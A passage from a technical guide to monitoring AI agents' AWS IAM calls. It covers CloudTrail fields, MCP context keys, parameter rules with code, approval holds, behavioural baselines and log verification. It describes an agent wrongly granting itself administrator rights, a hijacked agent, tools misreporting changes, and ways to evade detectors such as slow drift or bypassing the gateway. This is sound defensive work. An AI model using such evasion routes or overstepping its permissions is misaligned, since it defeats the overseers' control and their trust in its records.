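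    "policyArn": "arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AdministratorAccess"
  },
  "responseElements": null,
  "requestID": "req-6f19",
  "eventID": "evt-83d0",
  "readOnly": false
}
```

The session name here begins with the full correlation identifier because another session could also have a call 118. The name is 60 characters long, which is within AWS's limit. The region is us-east-1 wherever the agent runs because AWS logs IAM changes there, so a trail that covers only another region can miss them.

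According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the response field is empty for every read-only call. CloudTrail therefore records that the agent listed a role's policies, but not the list it received. The field is also empty for AttachRolePolicy, which returns nothing useful, so the call succeeded if the event has no error code. If the parameters exceed 100 kilobytes, CloudTrail drops them instead of shortening them. IAM policies are much smaller than that, but a large template might exceed the limit.

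The event contains the policy's name but not its text, and AWS can change the text while keeping the name. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess*, a page on a site that tracks AWS's ready-made policies, lists 113 versions of that policy since 2019, the latest from 30 October 2026. An investigator who finds "ReadOnlyAccess" in an old event therefore needs the version that was in force on the day of the event. The policy now covers 3,061 actions, some of which can read stored secrets, so a rule that treats the name as harmless is wrong.

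Events usually reach the customer's storage about five minutes after the call, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. An agent working at the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion could make 14 more calls before anyone received an alert. When an event is late, CloudTrail adds a field that gives the reason, such as a delivery delay or an outage. It can also send a correction later, with the identifier of the event it corrects. A program that reads the log should accept late events and corrections, and should sort events by time, because AWS doesn't write them to its files in order.

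### How AWS marks calls from agents

Rules can be stricter for agents than for engineers only if the log shows which of them made each call. A shared role prevents this. AWS's maturity scale for agent identities puts shared roles at the lowest level and a dedicated role for each agent one level higher. A dedicated role is the simplest way to mark an agent's calls, and it works whichever route the calls take.

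AWS also marks calls that pass through its managed MCP servers. It announced four of these in preview in December 2025, and by May 2026 the general one was available to all customers, as InfoQ's *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance* (2026) reported. The server passes the call to the AWS service with two extra values, which AWS calls context keys:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for a call through any of these servers;
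- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` gives the particular server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

An IAM policy can deny a call based on either value. CloudTrail records the server's name in the additional data of the resulting event.

The general server also logs its own CallTool event, with an exact copy of the parameters it received and an MCP session identifier. This could spare an investigator a lot of guesswork, but AWS categorizes the event as "Data", and a trail saves data events only if the customer selects them. The event also omits the prefix that the agent's software adds to a tool's name, so `aws___retrieve_skill` in the harness log appears as `retrieve_skill` in CloudTrail.

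Operators who wrote rules during the preview should recheck them. Some rules kept agents out by denying permissions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`. AWS says these permissions no longer have any effect, so those rules no longer block agents, though they still look intact. They need to use one of the two context keys instead.

A missing mark doesn't prove that a person made the call, because an agent that uses the AWS command-line program or a local MCP server sends requests without the mark. The older open-source servers from AWS Labs still work, but AWS Labs lists the context keys as a feature of their successor. The mark also doesn't identify which agent made the call.

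Newer features come closer to that. Steele (2026) built a demonstration for agents on engineers' laptops, described in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*. A small program detects the agent from variables that the agent's software sets, and a login server puts the result in a signed token. The CloudTrail event then contains the engineer's name, the agent's name and the agent's session identifier. The session identifier field would suit a correlation identifier, though it covers a session and not a single call. Steele calls the detection best-effort because a malicious agent could start the program without those variables. Steele also hadn't closely reviewed the demonstration's AI-generated code.

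AWS is also previewing separate identities for agents that share a role, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. The service that runs the agent supplies the identity, so it is better evidence than Steele's variables, which rely on the agent's own claim. The preview covers only two AWS services, so the deployment agent would still need its own role if it ran anywhere else.

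### Five rules on parameters

The repair the engineer wanted and the mistake the agent made are both AttachRolePolicy calls. An alarm on the call name alone would fire for both, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Each rule below therefore combines a call name with a condition on the call's parameters.

| Rule | Calls | Flag when | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Administrator rights | AttachRolePolicy, PutUserPolicy, CreatePolicyVersion and similar | The policy allows all actions, or all IAM actions, on all resources | Setting up a new account |
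| 2. Outside account | CreateRole, UpdateAssumeRolePolicy | The trust policy admits everyone, or an account not on the company's list | A new supplier |
| 3. Credentials for someone else | CreateAccessKey, CreateLoginProfile, UpdateLoginProfile | The agent's grant doesn't mention that user | Routine replacement of keys |
| 4. Powerful role for a service | Calls that create or change functions, machines or stacks | The chosen role has permissions that the agent lacks | Deployment of a new service |
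| 5. Weaker logging | StopLogging, DeleteTrail, UpdateTrail, PutEventSelectors | The change stops, moves or narrows a trail that the audit depends on | A planned move to new storage |

A trust policy is the part of a role that lists who may use it. This Python program applies a simple version of rule 1 to a CloudTrail event:

```python
import json

GRANTS = {"AttachRolePolicy", "AttachUserPolicy", "AttachGroupPolicy",
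          "PutRolePolicy", "PutUserPolicy", "PutGroupPolicy",
          "CreatePolicyVersion"}
ADMIN = "arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AdministratorAccess"

def as_list(value):
    return value if isinstance(value, list) else [value]

def allows_everything(document):
    return any(
        s["Effect"] == "Allow"
        and "*" in as_list(s.get("Action"))
        and "*" in as_list(s.get("Resource"))
        for s in as_list(json.loads(document)["Statement"]))

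def grants_admin(event):
    if event["eventName"] not in GRANTS:
        return False
    params = event.get("requestParameters") or {}
    document = params.get("policyDocument")
    return params.get("policyArn") == ADMIN or (
        document is not None and allows_everything(document))
```

It returns `True` for call 118. The program must check the event name because removing the administrator policy has the same parameters as adding it. It parses the policy as JSON because AWS accepts either a single value or a list for the same field, and a text search could easily miss one form.

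The simple version doesn't recognise a policy that allows everything except a short list of actions. If the agent attaches a policy that the company wrote, the event contains only the policy's name, such as "release-helper", so the rule has to look up the text. A production rule should pass that text to a tool that works out which actions the policy permits.

The rules should also cover calls that AWS refused, so that someone finds out why the agent tried.

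Researchers have since asked whether the circumstances of a call can improve such rules. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) uses 534 observations from a real AWS account and cites TAC as one source for its test scenarios. In 207 pairs, the policy and surroundings were identical and only the behaviour recorded in CloudTrail differed, such as how the user had logged in or how many errors came first. A model given this behaviour ranked the suspicious case higher in 200 pairs, while a model given only the policy and its effective permissions had to score both cases the same.

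The result is weaker than it looks because a fixed formula, rather than a security analyst, set the priorities. Its inputs included how new the login method was and when the activity took place. The model may mainly have recovered that formula from related fields in the log.

Elsharkawy considers an administrative grant less urgent when a verified deployment pipeline makes it. The deployment agent fits that description almost perfectly, so its mistake could end up near the bottom of the alert queue. Context can help staff decide which alert to read first, but it shouldn't cancel an alert from rule 1.

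### Joining tool records to cloud events

The rules find dangerous calls that appear in a log. The operator has to match the gateway's records with CloudTrail to find calls that are missing from the agent's records or differ from them. The two-way comparison between a harness and a gateway also works here, with a few changes for the cloud.

One tool call can lead to several cloud events. For call 118, CloudTrail should contain the AssumeRole request that opened the session, a request for the role's policies, the policy attachment, and a second request for the policies. The operator therefore needs a list of the events to expect from each tool, and must match each event to no more than one tool call.

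For each event, the program can try these keys in order:

1. The request identifier that AWS returned, if the gateway received an answer.
2. The correlation identifier in the session name.
3. The call's name, parameters and time, as a weaker match.

It should then convert the context hash and the parameters to matching formats and compare them. The hash is in hexadecimal in the audit record but in base64url in the session name. The tool's parameter "AdministratorAccess" has to be converted to the full identifier that AWS uses.

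| Mismatch | Possible ordinary cause | Possible serious cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud event without a tool record | An engineer or an AWS service used the role | The agent bypassed the gateway, or the recorder omitted the call | Who opened the session |
| A tool record without a cloud event | The event is late, or the request never reached AWS | The tool reported a change it didn't make, or someone reduced the logging | The current state of the role |
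| Different parameters | The two systems write the same name differently | Something changed the request after the gateway approved it | The component that sent the request |

A cloud event without a tool record is usually the most urgent, because the change has already happened and nothing explains it. The recorder should have written its first entry before the event arrives, so the operator can raise the alarm immediately.

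The program should wait longer before flagging a tool record that has no cloud event. For IAM calls, an hour seems reasonable, followed by a direct check of the role. The program should leave out calls that the gateway refused, since they shouldn't have a cloud event. If many records lack events at once, the trail has probably stopped logging.

If the parameters really differ, the cloud event is the better evidence of what took effect. Suppose the gateway's record has "ReadOnlyAccess" and CloudTrail has "AdministratorAccess" under the same request identifier. Either the record is false or the request changed on its way to AWS, and in both cases the investigator has only a few components to check. If the parameters agree but the context hash doesn't, the gateway may have reused a session from earlier work. The investigator then can't rely on the hash to show which instructions the agent had.

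In the running example, the join finds no discrepancy because the gateway recorded the call accurately. The identifier `req-6f19`, the role and the policy match in both logs, and the same hash begins with d94e in one and 2U in the other, as expected. Only rule 1 detects the problem. If it runs on CloudTrail events, the alert arrives at about 14:37, five minutes after the role gained administrator rights.

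### Which calls to hold for approval

The gateway should therefore apply the same five rules to the tool's parameters before it sends a call, and hold any call that matches until a person approves or rejects it. The rules on CloudTrail remain useful for calls that don't go through the gateway.

The gateway should also hold any permission change for review unless it clearly reduces permissions or is on an agreed list of narrow grants, such as read access to one storage bucket for a named role. Holding every change would be safer in theory, but the company with 2 million calls a day might have 2,000 permission changes a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 67 hours of work a day, and tired reviewers approve things they haven't read. Listing identities and taking on a familiar role can go ahead, since they change nothing.

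A hold in the gateway works only for calls that reach it. The agent's ordinary role should therefore have no permission to change IAM or CloudTrail. After an approval, the gateway can take on a second role that has this permission, make the one approved change and end its use of that session. For agents that use an AWS-managed MCP server, a policy can block the main calls directly:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
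  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "NoPermissionChangesThroughMCP",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "iam:Attach*Policy",
      "iam:Put*Policy",
      "iam:CreatePolicyVersion",
      "iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion",
      "iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy",
      "iam:CreateAccessKey",
      "iam:*LoginProfile",
      "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
      "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail"
    ],
    "Resource": "*",
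    "Condition": {
      "Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}
    }
  }]
}
```

AWS evaluates this policy before it carries out the call, so there is no five-minute gap. The list is deliberately short and doesn't cover roles that the agent passes to services. Those need a restriction on `iam:PassRole` in the agent's own permissions.

A hold would have stopped call 118 at the gateway. The reviewer would have seen the engineer's request, "Repair failing release 5521", next to a proposal to give the release role full administrator rights, and could have approved read access to the one bucket instead.

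## Finding unusual IAM behaviour with baselines

A rule can flag or hold only behaviour its designer anticipated. Suppose that one night the deployment agent reads the policies of 300 roles, most of which belong to teams whose releases it has never handled. It has permission to read roles, the reads change nothing, and they match none of the five parameter rules. Someone should still investigate, because an intruder looking for a way to gain permissions would probably start by reading role policies.

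To flag these calls, the operator needs a baseline, which is a summary of past behaviour that a program can compare with each new call. If the agent normally reads two or three roles per task, a task that reads 300 will stand out even if no rule covers it. But a baseline describes what an agent has done, which may differ from what it should have done. The operator still needs the fixed rules, because an agent that has attached the administrator policy every week since its first day will look normal against its baseline.

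### Whose history, which features and which window

The designer first has to decide whose past behaviour counts as normal.

| History of | Works well when | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent does similar work every day | A new agent has no history |
| A cloud role | The operator has only CloudTrail to work with | It mixes everyone who uses the role |
| A type of task | Requests have labels such as "repair release" | Someone has to assign the labels |
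| A peer group | Several agents do the same job for different teams | A varied group makes almost anything look normal |

The best baseline for the deployment agent is probably its own history for each type of task. Creating an access key is normal when the task is to replace old keys but unusual when the task is to repair a release. The task label should come from the ticket system, because an agent that labelled its own tasks could choose whichever label made its calls look normal. Until a new agent has enough history, the operator can use its peers' history.

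The action and the resource are usually the most useful features. The region can be informative for services such as virtual machines, but is useless for IAM changes, since AWS logs them all in us-east-1. Time of day works for engineers and scheduled jobs, but less well for an agent that starts whenever a release fails. The rate of calls can reveal an unusually large search like the 300 role reads. A rising error rate may mean the agent is trying one permission after another to find out which it has.

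The context hashes shouldn't go into the score as ordinary features, because a new engineer produces a new authority hash and the detector would treat every newcomer as a major anomaly. The hashes are more useful for grouping calls and explaining changes in behaviour.

A baseline's window is the period it covers. If an agent replaces keys once a month, a seven-day window will make the task look new every time. A 90-day window includes earlier replacements, but takes longer to adapt when the agent's work changes. It seems sensible to use a long window for rare actions and a short one for rates.

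### Scoring a rare action

The simplest useful baseline counts how often an agent has performed each action. Suppose an agent has made N = 10,000 IAM calls, drawn from V = 200 possible actions. For an action a that occurred n_a times, the estimated probability and the surprise are:

- p(a) = (n_a + 1) / (N + V)
- surprise(a) = −log₂ p(a)

Add-one smoothing adds one to every count so that an action that has never occurred does not get a probability of zero and an infinite score. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the action is half as likely.

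| Action | Past calls | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| GetRole | 6,000 | 0.8 bits |
| An action used now and then | 100 | 6.7 bits |
| An action used once | 1 | 12.3 bits |
| AttachRolePolicy | 0 | 13.3 bits |

The score measures how unfamiliar a call is, not how dangerous it is. If the agent has never listed users, ListUsers also gets 13.3 bits, although it changes nothing. The operator should combine the score with the class of the call, so that an unfamiliar grant ranks above an unfamiliar read.

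The highest possible score also depends on the amount of history. After 100 calls, an action that the agent has never used gets 8.2 bits. A fixed threshold of 10 bits would therefore raise no alerts while an agent is new, which is when mistakes seem most likely.

The method can include parameters too. Suppose the agent did attach policies, in 50 of its 10,000 calls, and the company has 20 policies. The agent attached its usual policy 30 times and never attached the administrator policy. The action alone scores 7.6 bits. The usual policy adds 1.2 bits, for a total of 8.8, and the administrator policy adds 6.1, for a total of 13.8. A detector that counted only action names would give both calls the same score.

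### What other methods can detect

Rarity scores treat each call separately, so they miss a familiar action that the agent suddenly performs unusually often. A rate test compares the number of calls in a period with the usual number. If an agent makes two permission changes a day on average, and the changes occur independently, the chance of nine or more in a day is about 0.00024, or about once every eleven or twelve years.

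But an agent's calls are rarely independent. If a task that requires nine changes comes up every four or five days, the average is still two a day, and nine in a day is routine. Counting tasks instead of calls avoids much of this problem.

An isolation forest detects unusual combinations of features. It builds many random decision trees, each of which repeatedly picks a feature and splits the data at a random value. An unusual session is isolated after few splits. If ordinary sessions involve one to three roles and one session involves 300, a random split between 1 and 300 separates that session about 99% of the time. An isolation forest can also detect a session with a moderately high error rate and a moderately unusual set of roles, even if neither would raise an alert by itself. It usually works from a summary of each session, which omits the order of the calls.

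A sequence model estimates which call is likely to come next. The deployment agent normally lists a role's policies before it attaches one, so attaching a policy without listing them first would get a high anomaly score. Calls that run in parallel can appear in any order, so the program should treat them as a group. Otherwise it will report changes in network timing as changes in behaviour.

A graph model represents accounts and resources as points, and calls as links between them. It can flag a link between an agent and a resource that only another team's agents use, even if the action itself is common.

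### A graph model on real CloudTrail logs

In *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike tested such a model on 60 days of logs from five organisations. Their system uses one graph that connects accounts with resources and another that connects accounts with types of event. They trained it on the first 95% of each log and used it to score the rest, about three days. A security expert then rated everything it flagged.

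For comparison, the team built a simpler detector that adds up weights and raises an alert at 0.5. Typical weights are 0.15 for a rare resource, 0.2 for a rare service, 0.1 for a rare action and 0.05 for a rare client program. Errors and bursts of more than 50 events in five minutes can each add as much as 0.2. A call with a rare resource, service and action scores 0.45, so a grant that is unfamiliar in all three respects could pass if the agent made it without errors or a burst of events.

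Added up over the five organisations, the expert's ratings were:

| Rating | Graph model | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|
| No security risk | 942 | 3,282 |
| Low risk | 114 | 75 |
| Medium risk or higher | 10 | 1 |
| All alerts | 1,066 | 3,358 |

About 12% of the graph model's alerts involved some possible risk, compared with 2% for the weighted rules. That is an improvement for the person reading them, but about 88% were still false alarms. Seven of the ten most serious alerts came from a single organisation, and one expert made all the ratings. Nobody read the events that neither detector flagged, so the number of missed attacks is unknown.

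In one known miss, someone deleted a storage bucket by hand and only the weighted rules flagged it. The graph model treated the deletion as a repeat because the same account had used the same bucket shortly before. The same error could easily occur with the deployment agent, which reads a role's policies several times before it changes them.

The team also skipped every event whose record had no full resource identifier at the top level. Call 118 attached the administrator policy, but its event lists the policy's identifier only among the request parameters, so the graph model would probably never have received that event.

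### What AWS's detectors model

Operators can also use AWS's own baselines. GuardDuty is a service that looks for threats in an AWS account. According to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021), it gained eight alerts for anomalous behaviour that year. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* now sorts them by the stage of an attack:

| Stage | Example calls | Default severity |
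|---|---|---|
| Discovery | GetRolePolicy, ListAccessKeys | Low |
| Gaining permissions | AddUserToGroup, PutUserPolicy | Medium |
| Keeping access | CreateAccessKey | Medium |
| Collecting credentials | GetSecretValue | Medium |
| Avoiding detection | StopLogging | Medium |

The 300 role reads would therefore produce a low-severity alert at most, which many teams never open.

AWS's *Finding details* describes the baseline behind these alerts. GuardDuty evaluates every request to the account and keeps one profile for the account and another for each identity. The profiles include the network each request came from, the client program and, for the account, the user's name and type. An analyst can look up how common each action is. AWS labels an action "rare" if it happens less than monthly, "infrequent" if several times in a month, and "frequent" if at least weekly.

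AWS refers to a "training period" without giving its length. It doesn't publish the threshold for an alert, how much each factor counts, or how often the alerts are wrong. The factors it lists don't include the policy in a request, although the list may be incomplete. An operator can't tell from the documentation whether GuardDuty would distinguish a request that grants the administrator policy from one that grants read access to one bucket.

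According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, GuardDuty AI Protection, a newer option, builds baselines of how each identity calls AI models, including which models it uses and how much text it sends. It could reveal that a thief was using the deployment agent's credentials to run models at the company's expense. It doesn't build a baseline of the role changes that an agent makes, so it is less relevant to agents than its name suggests.

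CloudTrail Insights is much simpler and measures only rates. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail Insights* says that, for management calls such as those to IAM, Insights compares the rates of write calls and errors with earlier levels. The 300 role reads would not affect the write rate, so Insights would miss them unless many failed.

The baseline is each action's average across the whole account over at least the preceding seven days. The alert lists up to five identities that contributed most. If other tools in the account attach hundreds of policies a day, a few more from the deployment agent will barely change the average.

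AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails* includes an example in which three calls in five minutes triggered an alert. The baseline was one call in 11,336 minutes, or almost eight days. All three calls came from roles that belong to a deployment service, and AWS doesn't say that anything was wrong with them. A company whose agents deploy software could expect many alerts of this kind. The documentation doesn't give the size of the increase needed to trigger an alert.

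In that example, Insights identifies each caller by its role, without a session name. An operator who builds their own baseline should do the same. The gateway in the running example opens a uniquely named session for each IAM call, so a program that counted full session identifiers would treat every call as the first from a new caller.

### Adding behaviour to a policy's risk score

Elsharkawy's October 2026 study, which used matched pairs and a formula-based target to produce the parameter rules, also measured how much each kind of information helps to rank policy changes for review. The data come from one AWS research account and cover 13 kinds of scenario and 12 patterns of behaviour, of which five are harmless and seven hostile. Elsharkawy trained three versions of a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so an analyst can check why a case scored high.

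| Information given to the model | Features | Average error | Rank correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy and the permissions it gives | 15 | 4.89 | 0.40 |
| The above, plus the account's surroundings | 28 | 4.53 | 0.57 |
| The above, plus behaviour in CloudTrail | 42 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

The target scores range from 4.6 to 53.9. In one pair, the model with all 42 features gave an administrator policy 16.3 points when someone in an established role attached it after logging in with a second factor. It gave the same policy 24.1 points when the call came from an unfamiliar program, without a second factor and after failed attempts to list identities.

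For an analyst with limited time, the gain is smaller than the errors suggest. Of the 30 high-priority cases, the policy-only model put nine in its top ten and the full model put ten. In the top 50, the model without behaviour included all 30, while the full model included 28.

The study also provides little evidence about baselines. Elsharkawy removed the three features that would have measured a departure from history (a first-time action, an unusual actor and an unusual time) because each had the same value in every run. The remaining features mostly describe the circumstances of the call. Elsharkawy avoided splitting related policies between the training and test data, but the 12 behaviour patterns recur throughout the data, so the model had probably been trained on most of them. Elsharkawy didn't test how it would handle a new pattern.

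The full model scored activity too low when an attacker deliberately spaced out their calls, and too high when administrators did routine maintenance with unfamiliar command-line tools.

### Tests on agent traffic

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats detecting abnormal agent behaviour as one of the field's four branches. A limited search found no evaluation of such detectors on agents' IAM calls, so the closest evidence is about other tools.

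*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses 4,402 sessions in which agents worked with calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search through MCP. Of these, 3,797 contained an attack that changed a tool's inputs, outputs or both. Zavrak tested detectors on tasks that didn't appear in training and measured the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

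A graph model reached 0.64 with only the tool's name, the length of the response and a coarse hash of the parameters. With the text of the parameters and responses, it reached 0.917, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975. An operator whose log contains only parameter hashes, as Sharif's format requires, would get a result much closer to 0.64. This is another reason to keep the parameters of IAM calls readable.

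When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both training and testing, the result without content rose from 0.64 to 0.898, because the detector could recognise tasks instead of attacks. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor tested its detector on tasks that were not in the training data.

Even the best detector flagged 7% of normal sessions. The graph model also caught only 37% of the 57 test attacks that changed only a tool's input. Those attacks are the most similar to call 118, where the tool was right and one parameter was wrong. The results may not carry over to cloud agents. All the attacks were on agents running one model, and the detectors needed labelled examples of attacks, which few operators have.

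*TraceAegis* (2025) needs less access to the agent. It uses each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway can collect without the agent's prompts or reasoning. Zavrak notes that *TraceAegis* still needs labelled templates for each scenario.

### Why agents are hard to baseline

Agents work in bursts, which can trigger false alarms. An agent may be idle for hours and then make 50 calls in a few minutes because a release has failed. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem with pipelines, the automated systems that build and release software. Their call rates far exceeded those of individual users, and they caused 31% of the false alarms. Separate settings for pipeline roles, along with measures for travelling staff and planned maintenance, reduced the false alarm rate from 6.7%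 to 4.1%. Agents probably need their own settings too.

Agents also take on new tasks without any change to their code. If an engineer asks the deployment agent to do something that no agent in the company has done before, most of its calls will be unfamiliar. A hijacked agent would look much the same to the detector. The alert should therefore include the engineer's original request, so that the person reading it can check whether the calls fit that request.

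A shared role hides differences between agents. If one agent reads logs, another replaces keys and a third repairs releases, a baseline for their shared role makes all three activities look normal for each agent. An intruder who takes over the log reader can then create access keys without standing out. Giving each agent its own role solves this. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), AWS will go further with a service called AWS IAM for Agents, which will give every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity.

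A model upgrade can change behaviour overnight. Suppose the deployment agent's calls to AttachRolePolicy rise from five a day to 40. The hashes of its authority and configuration help to explain the rise:

| Authority hash | Configuration hash | Likely explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Changed | An upgrade, or an edit to the instructions or tools | The record of the change |
| Changed | Same | Another user or another grant | Whether the grant is valid |
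| Changed | Changed | A new deployment, or someone imitating the agent | Both of the above |
| Same | Same | A new task, a planted instruction or gradual drift | The request and the conversation |

If the configuration hash changed at 9:00 and the rise began at 10:00, an upgrade is the likely cause. The new behaviour may still be unacceptable, because the new model may handle permissions less safely. An upgrade may also leave the hash unchanged if the provider changes the model but keeps its name.

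When an agent's configuration changes, the operator should keep the old baseline for comparison and collect a new one alongside it. If every change started a fresh baseline, anyone who can edit the agent's instructions could erase its history with a trivial edit. Running the upgraded agent on old tasks in a test account would provide some history before the release.

Slow drift is the hardest problem because the detector learns from the behaviour it is supposed to check. Suppose it raises an alert when a day's call count is more than three times the average of the previous seven days. An intruder who starts at ten calls a day and doubles that number each week never triggers the alert, but is making 10,240 calls a day after ten weeks.

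Drift can happen without an intruder. If the agent attaches the administrator policy and nobody reacts to the alert, the call becomes part of its history. After 50 such calls, the surprise of AttachRolePolicy has fallen from 13.3 bits to 7.7. In Nandan and colleagues' graph model, repeated events also tend to look normal over time, even if they never occurred in the training data.

Nandan and colleagues partly counter this by training the model to score refused calls and unfamiliar client programs as unusual, however common they are in the training data. An operator can also keep flagged calls out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. Comparing current behaviour with a fixed baseline from several months ago helps too, if a person has checked that baseline and the agent's later calls can't change it.

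### How many alerts are real

Even a detector with an accurate baseline can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful calls are so rare. Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 IAM calls a day, of which five are harmful, and the detector catches 95% of the harmful ones. It then finds 4.75 a day on average. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags one of the 49,995 harmless calls:

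| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than one alert in 100 flags a harmful call, and staff who spend two minutes on each alert need almost 17 hours a day to review them. At 0.01%, about half of alerts do so. The table overstates performance at the lowest rate because it assumes that the detector still catches 95% of harmful calls. In practice, a stricter threshold misses more of them.

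If the 50,000 calls form 5,000 sessions and five of those contain an attack, Zavrak's best detector would flag about 355 normal sessions and four or five attacked ones. Only about 1.3% of its alerts would be real, even though it scores very well on the benchmark.

An operator can raise the share of alerts that are real without a better detector by applying the existing one to fewer calls. If 2,000 of the 50,000 calls change permissions and all five harmful calls are among them, a false alarm rate of 1% produces 20 false alarms a day and 19% of the alerts are real. However, the detector then no longer covers searches such as the 300 role reads. Reading a weekly list of the most unusual sessions would cover those with less work than responding to alarms.

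Requiring two signals, such as a rare action and an unusual rate, can also reduce false alarms. If each signal had a false alarm rate of 1% and the two were independent, both would occur in only 0.01% of harmless calls. But they are rarely independent, because a new task can easily cause both.

The operator should measure how many alerts a baseline produces before anyone has to respond to them. IAMTrail's *GuardDuty Announcements* lists optional GuardDuty rules from September 2026 that have a dry-run mode, which counts how often a rule would have fired. The baseline can run the same way for a few weeks. Since almost all alerts are false at first, their number is a good estimate of the false alarm rate.

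Missed calls are harder to measure. Nandan and colleagues recommend that someone regularly read a random sample of the events that the detector didn't flag. With the numbers above, the detector misses one harmful call every four days, so only about one in 200 samples of 1,000 unflagged calls would contain one. The operator can get an answer sooner by planting test calls of different kinds at irregular times, for example by attaching the administrator policy to a role that no program can use. If the detector flags 95 of 100 planted calls, it probably catches most real calls of the same kinds. The operator should then remove the planted calls from the history, or the detector will learn to accept them.

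## Checking the log and drawing conclusions from it

An investigator who opens the log to explain an alert, planted or real, first has to check whether the entries are still the ones the recorder wrote. A fixed routine helps, because someone who goes straight to the interesting entry may build an explanation on it before noticing that the log no longer matches its checkpoint.

### The verification routine

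1. Get the latest checkpoint from the outside party that holds it, not from the operator.
2. Recompute every hash from the contents of the entries and compare the result with the checkpoint.
3. Compare the number of entries with the checkpoint, and look for gaps and repeats in the sequence numbers.
4. Check each signature against the key that was valid when the recorder signed.
5. Decrypt a sample of payloads and compare them with their digests.
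6. Reconcile the log with an independent record of the same calls, in both directions.

The checkpoint comes first because a shortened log can still look valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that removing entries from the end of a valid chain leaves a valid chain, so only a count and a hash stored elsewhere can reveal that entries are missing.

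The checker must recompute the hashes, not just compare stored ones. The developer Marques describes a checker in *Per-agent hash chain, with a verifier that re-derives* that only compared the previous hash stored in each entry with the preceding entry's stored hash. Such a checker accepts an entry with altered contents as long as the stored hashes stay the same. Microsoft's check for tamper-evident databases recomputes each block's hash, compares it with the stored one and then compares it with any digests the user supplies from elsewhere.

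A checker should report what kind of break it found, since the causes differ. Kodathala's gateway distinguishes a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry and an entry that doesn't match its own hash, but reports only the first break. AWS's validation command works backwards from the newest digest file and continues past a bad one. Its summary needs careful reading, because the log file total seems to cover only the files that the command could check. In AWS's sample output, one of 23 digest files fails, but the last line shows 63 of 63 log files as valid. The list contains no log files for the failed digest's hour, because the command can't check files without a valid digest.

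AWS tells customers to check a digest's signature by fetching the public keys for the digest's time range and picking the one whose fingerprint matches. A key's dates matter most after a theft. DigiCert (2020), a company that issues website certificates, shut down one of its public logs because an intruder might have obtained the signing key. It asked for replacements only for signed timestamps issued after 5 p.m. on 2 May. But a thief can put any date on a forged signature, so the checker should accept an exposed key's signature only if an outside party held the signed checkpoint before the exposure.

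If 1% of payloads are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample that size would probably miss a single altered payload, so a program should check every IAM payload. If a payload is missing, the log should contain a record of its erasure.

A log can pass all of these checks and still be missing a call, so the routine ends by comparing the log with an independent record. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design's goals, so an operator who uses their system has to arrange that comparison separately.

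### What a failed check may mean

| Failure | Innocent causes | Suspicious causes | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent checkpoint | A network or witness outage | The operator is holding it back to alter entries | Whether other logs' checkpoints reached the same witness |
| An entry doesn't match its hash | A changed schema or a damaged disk | Someone edited the entry | Another copy of the entry |
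| The log is shorter than the checkpoint | The checker left out archived files | Someone deleted the latest entries | The archive |
| A sequence number is missing or repeated | A crash, or two programs writing at once | Someone deleted or inserted an entry | The recorder's restarts |
| A signature fails | The checker used the wrong key | Someone forged the signature | The list of keys and their dates |
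| A payload doesn't match its digest | The checker hashed a compressed copy, or left out the salt | Someone substituted the payload | A backup of the payload |
| The independent record has an extra call | A late entry, or an engineer who used the same role | The agent bypassed the recorder, or the recorder omitted the call | Who opened the session |

An investigator can sometimes prove that a failed check had an innocent cause. On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program found that the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, one of DigiCert's public certificate logs, didn't produce the log's signed root. According to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), whose author runs the monitor, the problem was entry 65,562,066. The author computed the entry's correct hash, then flipped its bits one at a time until the result fitted the tree. The hash used in the tree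 differed from the correct one only in the lowest bit of the first byte.

A single wrong bit in a hash ruined DigiCert's Yeti2022 log. The error pointed to a hardware fault, because editing an entry would have changed about half of the hash's 256 bits. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) explains that a repair would have required finding data that produces the damaged hash, which nobody knows how to do. An operator with the same problem should keep the damaged log, start a new one and record the reason.

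Recomputing the hashes after a failed check until the log verifies destroys the evidence. bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, an operator's guide to agent-coordination software, recommends making a read-only copy before restarting anything, saving the checker's full output, and comparing the suspect lines with a copy on another system.

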